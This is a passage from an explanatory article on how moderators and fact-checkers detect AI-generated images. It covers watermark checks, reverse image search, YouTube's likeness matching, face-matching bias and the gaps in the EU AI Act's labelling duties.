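If the software finds a SynthID watermark, an AI generator or editing tool has almost certainly processed the picture. The content may still be true, as with an official translation of the deputy governor's speech, and a newspaper could use such a tool only to brighten a dark photograph. Somebody could also run a genuine, embarrassing picture through an AI editor to add a watermark, then dismiss the picture as synthetic.

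If the software finds no watermark, the moderator can only conclude that the picture probably didn't come straight from a generator that adds that watermark. The young woman's profile picture would have no watermark if it came from StyleGAN2. People who run a generator on their own computer can often switch its watermark off. Watermark checks therefore don't help anyone whose abuser chooses an unmarked tool, whether the victim is famous or obscure.

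### Earlier copies and trusted photographs

Fact-checkers look for earlier copies of an image, and reverse image search is one way to find them. The software reduces a picture or video frame to a compact description and compares it with descriptions of images it has collected from the web.

When a reverse image search finds no match, the video may be new, the original may never have been online, or the search engine may not have indexed it. An invented face usually has no earlier copy, but neither does a private photograph posted for the first time. The search works best for people with many pictures online. A forger can make a nude image of a schoolteacher from one picture in a closed group, and a search would never find the source.

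Trusted reference photographs have a similar limitation. In Kramer and colleagues' experiment, two labelled photographs helped viewers who barely knew a celebrity about as much as knowing the celebrity well. An electoral commission could collect recent pictures and short videos of every candidate and local official before a vote. Reviewers could use these to detect a poor likeness or an impostor, but not a good face swap. The collection would not help them check images of the polling clerk unless it included her.

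Collecting such pictures of private people would create other risks. A platform would have to store verified images of millions of people who had chosen not to publish any, and a leak would give forgers the material they need.

### Likeness matching

Likeness matching lets people search for fakes of themselves. In October 2025 YouTube began offering it to creators in its partner programme. To enrol, a creator supplies an identity document and a short video of their own face. Software turns the face into a string of numbers and compares it with the faces in newly uploaded videos. The creator then reviews the possible matches and can ask YouTube to remove a fake.

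This divides the work sensibly. The software judges identity, which is hard for a reviewer who has never seen the person. The enrolled person judges authenticity. People usually know whether they made a particular video, so they can do this from memory, and nobody has to study the skin for flaws.

However, face-matching software has shown something like the other-race effect. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms and found that many made more false matches for African and East Asian faces than for European ones. Several algorithms from China did not have this problem with East Asian faces, which suggests that training data matter for software much as childhood experience does for people. An enrolled person from an affected group would have more strangers' videos to look through.

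Enrolment does not require a person to have any pictures online, so the technology could in principle serve a schoolteacher as well as a film star. The platform decides who can enrol. A scheme for creators excludes most of the people in the deputy governor's province, and one that requires an account would not have helped the woman in the Instagram case, who had closed hers. Enrolment also leaves out people who have no identity document or have good reason not to give a company a scan of their face. A moderator therefore cannot conclude anything from the absence of a match unless she knows that the person has enrolled, and the technology cannot expose an invented person.

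### The European labelling duty

Records and watermarks would be more useful if every generator added them. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generators to mark the output in a form that software can detect. People and organisations that use AI professionally to make a deepfake must also tell viewers that it is artificial, though the duty is lighter for obvious satire and art.

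The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for both duties. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to give generators already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks. On that timetable, an older generator could lawfully produce unmarked pictures in the autumn, and those pictures would stay in circulation without marks.

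The duty to tell viewers that an image is a deepfake has two gaps. It does not apply to private, non-professional use, which includes a lot of abuse between people who know each other. The Act also defines a deepfake as something that resembles existing people, places or events, so a portrait of a woman who doesn't exist may fall outside the definition. The duty to mark generator output does cover her portrait, but it will be marked only if it was made with a generator that complies.

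Companies that sell generators in Europe may find it simplest to mark everything their generators produce, so the moderator could benefit even though the deputy governor's province is outside the EU. She would then catch more of the fakes that people make carelessly or without meaning to deceive. Someone who wants to keep voters away from the polls can still choose a generator that adds no mark.
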